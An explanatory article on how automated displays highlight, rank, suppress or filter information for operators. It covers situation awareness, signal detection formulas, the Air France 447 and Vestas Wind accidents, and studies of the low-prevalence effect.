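# Highlighting versus filtering information in automated displays

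## What highlighting, ranking, suppression and filtering do to the data

Automated displays select information for people who have more of it than they can read, such as air defence operators, control-room crews, radiologists and baggage screeners. Some displays mark or order the important items and leave everything else in view, while others remove the less important items. Both designs can use the same sensors and software, but they differ in what the operator can still find when the software makes a mistake.

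In an invented example, a radar display shows 100 aircraft, five of which are threats. The software scores every aircraft and picks out eight, of which four are threats and four are harmless. It misses the fifth threat, perhaps a small aircraft flying slowly along a civil air route. Designers could present this result in five ways.

Highlighting makes some items more conspicuous while keeping all of them on the display. The eight symbols turn red and the other 92 stay their ordinary green. The overlooked threat is one of the green ones. It looks the same as it would without the software, but the red symbols now compete with it for attention. Dimming keeps the eight at their usual brightness and fades the other 92 to grey, though they stay on the screen and keep moving. Ranking orders or groups all 100 by importance, for instance in a list with the highest threat score at the top, where the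 overlooked aircraft might be fortieth. With suppression, the main display shows only the eight symbols, but the operator can press a key to call up the other 92. With filtering, the display shows the same eight and the operator cannot call up the rest.

The suppressed screen and the filtered screen look identical at a glance, but the operator cannot find the fifth threat on the filtered screen, however carefully they look.

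### The distinction in the 2000 model of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished these designs by whether the raw data remain visible, meaning the readings, images or records before the automation selected, ranked or summarised them. Organising and highlighting keep the raw data visible, but filtering may not, because the software brings only selected items to the operator.

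The distinction belongs to a larger scheme that divides automation into four stages by the job it does. The first, information acquisition, covers scanning the sky and registering the returns in a radar system. Information analysis works on those returns, for example by projecting where an aircraft will be in two minutes. Decision and action selection might propose which aircraft to intercept, and action implementation carries out the choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a radar system may sort its tracks automatically while a person makes every decision.

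Highlighting, ranking and filtering fall under acquisition in this scheme. A threat score also requires some analysis, so most real displays of this sort span the first two stages. Together, these stages make up information automation, which gathers, selects or combines information for a person rather than deciding or acting. Analysis can also hide raw data. For example, if a display replaces an aircraft's height, speed and heading with a score of 62, it still shows the aircraft's symbol but no longer shows those readings.

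Information automation and decision automation are less distinct than the four stages suggest. Software that removes 92 aircraft from a display has in effect decided that nobody needs to look at them, even though its designers would class it as a tool for handling information.

### Suppression and filtering in alarm systems

The 2000 model does not specify whether an operator can call filtered items back. Designers of nuclear control rooms had to decide this, because a single disturbance can set off more than a hundred alarms within minutes. John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory and his co-authors distinguished three treatments of alarms in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). Filtering eliminates alarms that the software judges less important, irrelevant or otherwise unnecessary, and operators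 cannot access them. Suppression keeps the same alarms off the display, but operators can call them up on request, and the alarm system can bring them back when plant conditions change. Prioritisation, or ranking, presents every alarm in a way that conveys its importance.

Filtering spares operators distraction, but the designer may remove information that they use for another purpose, and must be sure that the software works in every plant condition. Suppression lets operators retrieve hidden information, but this adds work, usually when they are busy. Prioritisation hides nothing, so operators have to scan for the red alarms among the rest.

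Twenty years later, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which the agency's staff use to review control-room designs, kept the same distinction. The guidelines advise designers to filter only alarms that have no current operational significance to the crew, such as a warning of low discharge pressure at a pump after the crew has taken that fluid system out of service. They advise suppressing redundant and low-priority alarms instead, so that operators can still retrieve them. Reviewers may accept a design that departs from these criteria.

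Both documents warn that other authors use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably. The 2020 guidelines also recommend "time filtering", which means ignoring a reading that crosses its limit for a moment because of electrical noise. "Decluttering" can mean fading symbols or deleting them. Parasuraman and colleagues used "filtering" broadly enough to include a display with a key that restores everything. A buyer therefore can't tell from a promise to filter out unimportant items whether those items can be retrieved. Readers of an experiment on "filtered" displays likewise need to find out what the participants could retrieve.

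### Three questions for classifying a display

It is safer to ignore the label and ask what is visible by default, how much time and effort the operator needs to retrieve the rest, and whether the operator can tell that something is missing. The answers for the radar display follow.

| Design | Visible by default | Cost of reaching the other 92 | Can the operator tell that something is missing? |
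|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | All 100 aircraft, eight of them conspicuous | A look | Nothing is missing |
| Dimming | All 100, with 92 faint | A closer look | Nothing is missing |
| Ranking | All 100, in order of threat | Reading down the list | Nothing is missing if the whole list fits on the screen |
| Suppression | Eight | A key press, then a search | Only with a sign, such as a count of hidden aircraft |
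| Filtering | Eight | No action retrieves them | Only with a sign, and the aircraft stay out of reach |

A ranked list that runs to four pages shows only the first by default, and operators must scroll to see the other three. In the simulator trials that O'Hara's group ran for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators disliked having alarms on pages they could not see, and often gave up scrolling when the workload rose. Such a list comes close to suppressing anything below the first page. The 2020 guidelines accordingly say that operators should never have to page or scroll to see high-priority alarms. Dimming can have a similar effect if the faint symbols disappear against the background in a brightly lit room.

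Whether information is "visible" also depends on which display is meant. The alarm system in those trials offered two degrees of suppression. One removed alarms from the overview displays but left them on the detailed plant diagrams, where an operator working on the affected system would see them. The other removed them from both and kept them only on supplementary screens. Both are called suppression, but an operator is more likely to come across a suppressed alarm by chance with the first.

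Retrieval also has to happen in time to be useful. If the software writes every removed alarm to a log that engineers read the next day, the design is filtering for the crew on shift, because they have no access to the log.

The last question, whether operators can tell that data is hidden, is the easiest to forget because a filtered screen can look complete. An operator who sees only eight aircraft may take them for all the traffic, unless a line such as "92 hidden" shows that there are more to ask for. Under U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidelines, designers of alarm systems that show only the main event and suppress its consequences should make sure operators know that the consequence alarms occurred.

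### Situation awareness, hits and misses

Situation awareness is the usual term for what an operator knows about a situation. The National Academies chapter *Situation Awareness*, written to assess helmet-mounted displays for soldiers, uses Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, such as an aircraft flying low and slow to the north-west. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, for instance that this aircraft has left the air route and turned towards the ship. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, such as when the aircraft will come within range. The higher levels draw on the lower ones, so an operator who never perceives the aircraft has nothing to interpret or project.

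The same chapter points out that attention is limited and better awareness of some elements can reduce awareness of others. This applies to highlighting as well as filtering, because red symbols may draw the operator's eyes away from green ones in plain view. Operators may also become complacent, meaning they check the automation, or the data behind it, less than its reliability warrants.

The terms for describing what goes unnoticed come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell a signal from background noise. Here, a signal is an item or event that the operator needs to notice. Reporting a signal is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal that is not there is a false alarm, and passing over a harmless item is a correct rejection. The radar software scored four hits, one miss, four false alarms and 91 correct rejections, so its hit rate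 was 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate was 4 out of 95, or about 4%.

Two separate things produce these rates, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains in a short account of the theory. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell signals from noise at all. The criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. In the simplest model, where the evidence for signals and for noise follows two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves:

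*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the radar software, *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.73), or about 2.6. Lowering the threat score at which the software flags an aircraft would raise both rates without changing *d′*. The software might catch the fifth threat, but it would also flag more airliners. This threshold determines how many symbols turn red on a highlighted display and which aircraft the operator can see at all on a filtered one.

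The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report of 2000 describes an alarm system and its operator as two monitors working in sequence, each with its own sensitivity and criterion. An automation miss is a signal that the automation fails to mark, or wrongly hides or removes, while a missed signal is one that the operator and the automation together fail to detect. The slow aircraft on the air route is an automation miss under all five designs. Under highlighting, it becomes a missed signal only if the operator also overlooks it, but under filtering it becomes one immediately unless the operator learns of the aircraft another way, such as from a colleague on the radio or a second display.

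The display's design also changes prevalence, the share of items shown to the operator that are signals. Prevalence is 5% on the full radar picture and 50% on the filtered screen, where four of the eight aircraft are threats. Among the 92 aircraft that the software passed over, it is about 1%. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% in both real cancer screening and airport baggage checks. An operator who calls up the suppressed aircraft is therefore starting the kind of low-prevalence search that people do badly.

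### The recommendation on raw data

Parasuraman and colleagues judged automation first by its effect on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of acting wrongly. On that basis, they advised that designers could set information automation at a fairly high level, even when it is imperfect, as long as operators keep access to the raw data and know how unreliable the automation is.

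To catch an automation miss, an operator needs both access to the data and a reason to check it, which comes from knowing the error rate. An operator who believes the radar software is perfect won't check the green symbols. An operator who knows that it misses one threat in five still can't find the missed threats if the display has filtered them out.

Filtering also undermines operators' knowledge of the software's errors, a less obvious effect. Operators at a highlighted display sometimes spot a threat that the software failed to highlight, so they can roughly judge how often that happens. At a filtered display they see the false alarms but never the misses, so they learn from experience about only one kind of error. Someone else has to measure the misses and tell them. Suppression meets the condition of access in principle, but whether an operator retrieves the hidden data during a night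 shift depends on how much effort it takes and whether anything prompts them to do it.

All of this was a design argument based on few experiments. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report from the same year found that nobody had yet published an empirical comparison of filtering, suppression and prioritisation for alarms. In its 2020 guidelines, the regulator still treats the choice among them as an open issue. The recommendation makes sense where the automation misses things, because operators cannot detect what they cannot see. But it does not establish that operators will look at the items left in view, or that those items help more as a safeguard than they harm as clutter.

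## Working out what operators lose when data are removed

Whether an item should be displayed depends on what the operator would use it for. Designers can find this out before building anything through goal-directed task analysis, a method Mica Endsley developed to turn her definition of situation awareness into a list of requirements.

An analyst asks experienced operators what goals they are trying to achieve, rather than which screens they look at. The analyst then breaks each goal into decisions and lists what the operator has to perceive, understand and anticipate to make each one. The analyst ignores the existing equipment when making this list, because starting from the current display would carry over its omissions.

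The National Academies chapter *Situation Awareness* divides a soldier's information needs into global and local ones, which is a useful check on a list of what operators need to know. Global needs include the soldier's own position in a wide area, the movements of other units and the latest orders from headquarters. Local needs include whether the figure ahead is a friend or an enemy. An analyst who listed only global needs would overrate a helmet display that met those needs at the expense of local ones.

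### A worked example

Suppose the radar display with 100 aircraft is on a warship, and its operator has three goals. A much shortened analysis might look like this.

| Goal and decision | Perceive | Understand | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find attackers: is this aircraft a threat? | Each aircraft's position, height, speed and heading | Whether it is behaving like the civil traffic around it | When it will come within range of the ship |
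| Spare civil aircraft: is it safe to fire? | Airliners near the target and along the missile's path | Which of them the missile could hit by mistake | Where they will be when the missile arrives |
| Recover the ship's helicopter: can it land now? | The helicopter's position and fuel, and traffic near the ship | Whether its approach is clear | Whether the approach will stay clear, and how long the helicopter can wait |

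The designer then goes through the cells and asks whether the operator could still fill each one with only eight aircraft on the screen. The software picks aircraft by threat score, so it drops the helicopter and most of the airliners. The operator then cannot fill most of the second and third rows, even if the software never makes a mistake about threats. The first row also has a gap, because the operator cannot properly compare an aircraft with the civil traffic around it when most of that traffic has been removed.

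A gap matters less when the operator can get the information another way. The helicopter's pilot, for example, can report the fuel state by radio, so the operator doesn't need the radar display for that. It also helps to ask under what conditions each piece of information might disappear, since a display that meets every need on a normal day may not when a sensor breaks.

The analysis can only be as complete as its list of goals. In interviews, operators tend to describe the work they do every day, and they can easily leave out a goal that arises once in ten years.

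### How removal harms situation awareness

The most obvious loss is the item itself, as with the fifth threat. This happens only when the software makes an error, but the other losses can occur even when it classifies every aircraft correctly.

Operators can lose context when data are removed. A small aircraft flying low and slowly along an air route looks odd beside airliners seven miles up at four times its speed. Without the airliners, the operator sees only a symbol with a height and a speed, and has to remember what is normal there. Ordinary items can also carry information as a group. If six airliners in a row fly around the same patch of sky, something is probably wrong there, but a threat filter would remove all six because none is a threat.

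Threshold filters also hide an item's approach to the threshold. Suppose an aircraft leaves the air route 60 nautical miles from the ship and heads towards it at 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute. Its threat score is 30 when it turns, then rises by eight points a minute. The display shows only aircraft scoring above 60, so this one appears after four minutes, with a score of 62, when it is 40 nautical miles away. The operator has eight minutes before it arrives instead of twelve, and hasn't seen the turn that would explain what it is doing.

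An empty patch on a filtered display may mean that no aircraft is there, that the software classified an aircraft there as harmless, or that it lacked the data to classify one. All three look the same, and the operator is likely to assume that the patch is safe. Endsley considers poor awareness combined with high confidence the most dangerous state, because people who know they don't understand the situation usually hold back and look for more information, while confident people act and lead their colleagues to do the same.

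A team exercise that Endsley and two colleagues ran in 1996 suggests how partial information produces that confidence. Teams had to find objects, carry out a simulated bombing mission and reach a rendezvous on time. Some first watched a video that walked them through the exercise. Those teams did very well as long as events matched the video, but they were far more likely to fall into traps the researchers had set by making events depart from the instructions. An operator who has learned to trust a display that is usually right is in a similar position, although a video is not a filter.

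Removing data also makes it harder for operators to change goals. According to *Situation Awareness*, people switch between seeking information for their current goal and noticing things that suggest a new one. A soldier absorbed in searching a network for information may not hear the slight sounds of an enemy creeping up. The soldier's goal already limits what they notice, and a display that filters by the same goal removes cues they might still have caught. Suppose the warship's helicopter reports that it is low on fuel. An operator who has had all 100 aircraft in view already knows roughly where the traffic near the ship is, but one who has been watching only eight has to work that out from scratch while the helicopter waits, even if a single key brings back the other 92.

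### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later and published their *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012.

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally stop the aircraft from reaching a stalling angle, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. On this flight, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings dropped sharply, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without that protection. A stall warning remained, with a voice repeating "stall", a cricket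 sound and a light.

The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the warning stopped, although the aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning stopped because of a rule about data quality. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough air flowing past them, so when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the sensors' readings as invalid and the stall warning cannot operate. According to BEA, the rule mainly serves to prevent spurious warnings. An airliner moving that slowly is normally on the ground, where a stall warning would be a nuisance. This airliner was in the air, but it was so deeply stalled that its measured speed had dropped below 60 knots.

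About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. Pushing the nose down was the right thing to do, but a crew trying to work out what was happening heard it bring back an alarm that had been silent while the nose was held up.

The software therefore withheld the warning when the stall was at its worst. The crew had no way to call it up, and the A330 did not show them the angle of attack directly, so they couldn't check the reading. In that respect the design was closer to filtering than to suppression. The crew did know that data was missing. One pilot said "I have no more displays" and the other said that they had no valid indications. But BEA describes no sound or light that marks when the stall warning becomes inoperative, so the crew would have had to remember the 60-knot rule and connect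 it with the silence. They could still read their altitude, since one remarked that they were about to reach "level one hundred", roughly 10,000 feet, and they could see that they were falling without understanding why.

The missing stall warning can't explain how the stall began, because the crew had already heard the warning for 54 seconds before it stopped. BEA lists as causes the false speed readings, control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The second pilot was late to notice that the aircraft had left its flight path, and the crew recognised neither the approaching stall nor the stall itself. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that they never mentioned the warning. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that they may have thought it was spurious, or may have taken the shaking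 of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast.

Information that stayed on the display may also have misled the pilots. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) focuses on the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot which way to steer and that at times indicated that the nose should go up. Even so, the investigators could explain most, but not all, of the pilot's nose-up inputs.

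The pilots never spoke about the warning, so nobody can tell whether they were reassured when it stopped. There is a stronger case that the silence hindered the captain, who had been resting and returned to the cockpit within seconds of the warning stopping. He had to diagnose the stall after missing nearly all of the 54 seconds during which the stall warning sounded. The magazine Flying attributes the crash mainly to crew training and expectations, but also reports that the investigators asked for a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

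### Vestas Wind

The crew of the racing yacht *Vestas Wind* had figures in front of them, which made it harder to suspect that data were missing. On 29 November 2014, during a race around the world, the yacht ran onto a reef in the Indian Ocean at about 16 knots. All nine people aboard survived after spending the night on the hull as it broke up. Oxenbould, Honey and Hawley (2015) reconstructed the grounding for the race organisers in *Independent Report into the Stranding of Vestas Wind*.

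Electronic charts drop detail as the user zooms out. Hydro International's *Charting Aspects of the Volvo Ocean Race Stranding* describes how this hid the reef in the Cargados Carajos Shoals, a group of low islands and drying reef north-east of Mauritius. At the zoom level the navigator used, the chart named the shoals and showed them as a blue patch with depths of between 20 and 82 metres. The islands and the reef appeared only when the user zoomed in further. The navigator examined the area several times and each time took it for an underwater mountain with at least 40 metres of water over it. Oxenbould and colleagues think a prominent depth of 46 metres in the middle of the patch probably misled him.

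The skipper had in effect done a small task analysis. To find out whether there was a safe passage, he asked the navigator the right questions, about the depth, the current and the state of the sea. The navigator answered that the minimum depth was 40 metres and the current negligible, and that they would watch the sea as they approached. The yacht carried two laptops, but the team had a licence for detailed charts on only one of them. The other, used for weather and routing, could provide information on current and sea state but had only a coarse map of the world. The investigators could not establish which laptop the navigator had used to look up the depth.

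Whether the crew could have retrieved the reef depends on which laptop they were using. On the navigation laptop the reef was suppressed, meaning that someone who kept zooming in would have found it. On the weather laptop it was filtered out and would not have appeared at any zoom level. Several other teams had bought a second licence and could see detailed charts on both laptops.

Little on the screen suggested that anything was missing. The area had a name, a boundary and scattered depths, all safe for a yacht, whereas a blank area might have prompted a closer look. Yachting World's *Vestas grounding report more than just an expensive and embarrassing mistake* reprints a passage in which the investigators found that vital data was absent at most chart scales and that this "created a false impression" that the area was "safe to sail across".

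The organisers had also changed the permitted racing area late on, which wasted some of the teams' planning. The navigator went to sleep about three hours before the grounding, after a demanding day, and both he and the skipper were content to sail over the shoals. The yacht arrived in the dark, with rain squalls about, and the light that once marked the southern end of the shoals no longer worked. Hawley, one of the investigators, noted that most of the other teams shared many of *Vestas Wind*'s shortcomings. He and his co-authors therefore concentrated on two causes: the crew did not know about the danger, and the charts did not show it properly at several common zoom levels.

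Practical Sailor's *Operator Error Strands Vestas Wind* disputes that emphasis and gives charts and electronics only a small role. This view has some merit. Another crew in the race deliberately sailed close to the islands, in daylight, for tactical reasons. According to Sail-World, Vestas Wind's navigator told reporters that failing to zoom in further was "the big mistake I made". But a designer has to plan for users who stop looking once they have a plausible answer. The navigator was experienced, had days to prepare, and had a warning from his skipper that keeping the boat off the rocks came first. He looked at the right place on the chart and still didn't find what he needed.

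### What accidents cannot show

Both cases involve filters that failed. When a filter helps, there is no accident to report. The 60-knot rule may have prevented many false stall warnings, each of which would have made some crew take the next one less seriously, but investigators don't write that up. Nor does anyone report that a navigator crossed an ocean safely because the chart left out irrelevant depths.

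A designer cannot judge from accident counts whether a filter does more harm than good. The designer would also need to know how often the filter removed something useful, how often it spared the operator a distraction, and what followed in each case. Accident reports supply a few examples of useful information being removed and none of distractions being avoided. Their writers also know the outcome. An investigator knows that the reef was the one feature on the chart that mattered, but the navigator also had to track a tropical depression, catch rivals and survey most of an ocean.

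The reports establish that these mechanisms are real and can affect trained people using equipment that others considered good. The reports are weaker evidence that the missing data caused the accidents. Other crews in the race used electronic charts from the same supplier without hitting anything, and the Air France pilots failed to act on the stall warning while it was sounding.

### When the display shows too much

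Operators can also lose awareness when all the data are on the screen. *Situation Awareness* explains that at low and moderate workloads people may be well or badly informed however hard they are working, but at very high workloads awareness tends to suffer because they can attend to only part of the information. Stress makes this worse. People under threat notice less at the edges of a task, scan in a disorganised way and settle on an explanation before they have looked at all the evidence. The crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had too much information in 1979, when they faced a flood of alarms.

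There are signs of the same problem on Air France 447. Soon after the autopilot disconnected, while the aircraft was climbing and losing speed, the second pilot began reading out messages from the screen that lists faults, in a manner BEA calls disorganised. A designer who learned only the lesson about the stall warning, and so showed the crew more information, could have made those seconds harder for them.

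Overload can cancel the benefit of full data. If the radar operator needs three seconds to look at each aircraft properly, a sweep of all 100 takes five minutes, compared with 24 seconds for the filtered eight. The aircraft that turned towards the ship needed four minutes to cross the threshold and appear on the filtered display. On the full display, the operator next looks at it two and a half minutes after the turn, on average. This reduces the full display's advantage from four minutes to about a minute and a half, and one time in five the operator gets to the aircraft later than the filter would have shown it.

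With 200 aircraft, a sweep takes ten minutes and the average delay is five. The filtered display would then show the turn sooner, even though it hides the first four minutes of it. Real operators don't sweep in strict order, and an experienced one would look more often at aircraft near the ship, so the crossover would come at a different number of aircraft. There would still be a crossover, because past a certain amount of traffic operators don't have time to see the trend on the full display.

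Adding accurate information can still do harm. *Situation Awareness* notes that each new source gives soldiers more to combine with what they already see and hear, and that electronic displays attract attention because they are conspicuous. Leaving all the data in place for safety's sake therefore also affects how operators spend their time.

### Endsley's views on filtering

In design guidelines from the 1990s, Endsley advised against automatically filtering information according to the operator's current goal. She recommended that operators always have an overview of all their goals, along with detail on the one they are pursuing. She gave the example of a pilot evading a missile. A display that showed only what mattered for evasion would leave out the height of the ground, and the pilot could escape the missile but fly into a hillside.

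Endsley did, however, favour removing data that serves none of the operator's goals, including goals the operator may have later and those the operator should be thinking about but isn't. This test is stricter than the U.S. nuclear regulator's criterion, which depends only on an alarm's current significance and so allows filtering of the low-pressure alarm at an out-of-service pump. Under Endsley's test, that alarm could be filtered only if it were also irrelevant to the crew's later job of bringing the pump back into use, or if the system restored it before they began.

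Endsley also recommended reducing data by combining it. Pilots need the fuel quantity mainly to work out how long and how far they can still fly, and a display can show them that directly. This helps with understanding and anticipation, but it can limit access to the raw data. Endsley recognised that experienced people often identify a situation from its details, so the details need to remain available behind the summary. The blue patch on the *Vestas Wind* chart was a summary of this sort, and a navigator who had seen the islands would have known at once what it stood for.

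Her guidelines on highlighting follow from the same concern with goals. Designers should reserve bright colours and flashing for cues that ought to make operators switch to another goal. Using them for routine events would distract operators from their task needlessly.

Endsley put these recommendations forward partly as hypotheses. They follow from her model of how people pay attention, which makes them plausible, but the model can't predict how much removing irrelevant data helps or when an overview itself becomes clutter. Designers have to measure both with their own operators, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking them what they know.

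Her advice rules out the warship filter that keeps only eight aircraft, chosen by threat score, because it removes items needed for the other two goals. It allows a filter based on distance. Suppose that none of the decisions in the table requires looking more than 20 minutes ahead and that no aircraft in the area flies faster than 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. An aircraft more than 160 nautical miles away then can't affect any of those decisions, so the display can hide it until it comes closer. Even this filter can hide something the operator needs if the list of goals is incomplete. If an airliner 200 nautical miles away has to come down in the sea and the warship is the nearest vessel, the operator needs to find an aircraft that the filter has hidden.

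## Calculating which design misses fewer signals

A designer who knows what data the operators need still has to decide what to do with the items that the software rates as unimportant. Four rates are enough for a first estimate of which design finds more signals:

- *a* is the share of signals that the automation catches, by marking them on a highlighted display or letting them through a filter.
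- *c* is the share of marked signals that the operator detects on a highlighted display.
- *u* is the share of unmarked signals that the operator detects on the same display.
- *f* is the share of signals that the operator detects among those that pass a filter.

Of all signals, an operator using a highlighted display detects a share *ac* that the software has marked and a further share (1 − *a*)*u* that it has missed. On a filtered display, the operator can detect only the signals that the software lets through.

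Detection with highlighting = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Detection with filtering = *af*

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the first formula as part of the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 for people who receive yes-or-no advice from a machine. The second formula matches the paper's "yes/yes" rule, under which a team reports a signal only if both members detect it.

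Filtering finds more signals when *af* is greater than *ac* + (1 − *a*)*u*. Subtracting *ac* from both sides and dividing by *a* gives

*f* − *c* > *u*(1 − *a*)/*a*

The left side is how much better the operator detects the signals the software catches when everything else is removed. The right side is the number of signals the operator would have found among the unmarked items for each signal the software catches.

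Suppose operators detect 90% of marked signals (*c*) and 40% of unmarked ones (*u*) on a highlighted display, and 93% of the signals shown on a filtered one (*f*). If the software catches 95% of signals, operators find 87.5% of all signals with highlighting and 88.4% with filtering. If it catches only 80%, they find 80% with highlighting and 74.4% with filtering. The two designs perform equally when *a*, the share of signals the software catches, equals *u*/(*u* + *f* − *c*), or 0.40/0.43, which is about 0.93. With software that catches 80%, filtering could match highlighting only if operators detected every signal the filter let through.

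The break-even point depends heavily on *u*. If operators neglect the unmarked items and *u* falls to 0.05, the break-even point drops to 0.625. Experiments are needed to establish how far *u* does fall. At *a* = 0.80, this neglect reduces the share of signals found with highlighting from 80% to 73%, while the filter still finds 74.4%, so filtering comes out ahead only because highlighting got worse. A designer could respond by removing the unmarked items or by looking for ways to get operators to check them.

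Some software is so accurate that a filter needs to improve detection only slightly to miss fewer signals. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that sorts chest X-rays on its own, reports an average sensitivity of 97.8%, with a confidence interval from 94.8% to 99.1%. If *a* is 0.978 and *u* stays at 0.40, a filter misses fewer signals when it improves detection by more than 0.9 percentage points. Across the confidence interval, the required improvement runs from 0.4 to 2.2 points, a difference few experiments could measure.

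### Adding suppression

With suppression, the operator can still rescue a hidden signal by opening the hidden list and spotting it there. If *r* is the chance of opening the list and *s* the chance of then spotting the signal,

Detection with suppression = *af* + (1 − *a*)*rs*

The table uses the same rates as before and assumes that operators open the list half the time and then spot 40% of the signals in it.

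| Share of signals the software catches | Highlighting, *u* = 0.40 | Highlighting, *u* = 0.05 | Suppression | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 85.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| 93% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 86.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 73.0% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| 62.5% | 71.3% | 58.1% | 65.6% | 58.1% |

In this formula, suppression can never do worse than filtering, because the extra term cannot be negative. But in practice, an operator who stops to search the hidden list has less time for the main display. At *a* = 0.95, the extra term adds one percentage point, and a similar fall in *f* would cancel it.

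*r* has to be the chance that operators open the list when a signal is hidden in it. An average over all shifts could be far too high. For the operators who gave up scrolling in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission trials, for example, *r* would have been lowest in the disturbances that produce the most alarms.

### Why operators may find more on a filtered display

Filtering can miss fewer signals than highlighting only if *f* exceeds *c*, and it is not obvious that it does. An operator looking at eight red aircraft among 92 green ones could in principle treat the red ones as if they were alone on the screen. Then *c* would equal *f*, and highlighting would miss fewer signals as long as the operator found any that the software missed.

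Signal detection theory gives an ideal rule for how the operator should treat each group. If *p* is the chance that an item is a signal, given whether the software marked it, and if misses and false alarms cost the same, the operator should report the item when the evidence is at least

*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

times as likely to come from a signal as from a harmless item. Half the red aircraft are threats, so *β* is 1 for them. Only one of the 92 green aircraft is a threat, so *β* is 91. Without any marks, five in 100 are threats and *β* is 19.

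An operator who has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2, makes errors unrelated to the software's, and follows the ideal rule detects 84% of the threats among red aircraft and about 10% of those among green ones. Without marks, the same operator detects 32% of threats. A low *u* therefore doesn't prove that an operator was careless, since even one who followed the software's advice perfectly would miss most of the threats it failed to mark.

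In the experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, real operators shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. They are too cautious about marked items, which lowers *c*, and too ready to report unmarked ones, which raises *u*. Bartlett and McCarley's own volunteers judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their sensitivity came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient of the seven models tested. People who can see both the data and the marks evidently do not combine them well, so a filter could help.

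A filter also leaves fewer items, so the operator can spend longer on each. It raises the prevalence of signals too, which affects both how people search and how they judge what they find.

In the best-known experiment on prevalence, published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep answering "no" correctly start to end their searches sooner, before they reach the rare target. Later studies tracked eye movements, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers do look at fewer objects when targets are rare. They also become more reluctant to say "yes", so false alarms fall as misses rise.

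A radar operator watching a moving display never formally ends a search. For such displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses to how strongly an object must resemble a target before the searcher responds.

### How far the prevalence effect carries over to real work

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let some volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. Twenty volunteers looked for a tool among as many as 18 everyday objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Those who could change them missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the searchers had apparently seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. In fast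 work, then, a chance to correct an answer may bring part of the benefit of a filter without removing any information.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explains misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They cited a 2003 study in which prevalence did not significantly affect readers' accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

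Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) reported stronger evidence for an effect in radiology in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that prevalence stayed at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

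The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because one was real clinical work and the other was an experiment in which a false alarm would not have sent a healthy woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced the difference they found. That is reasonable, but motivated readers may also have been more careful to avoid false alarms.

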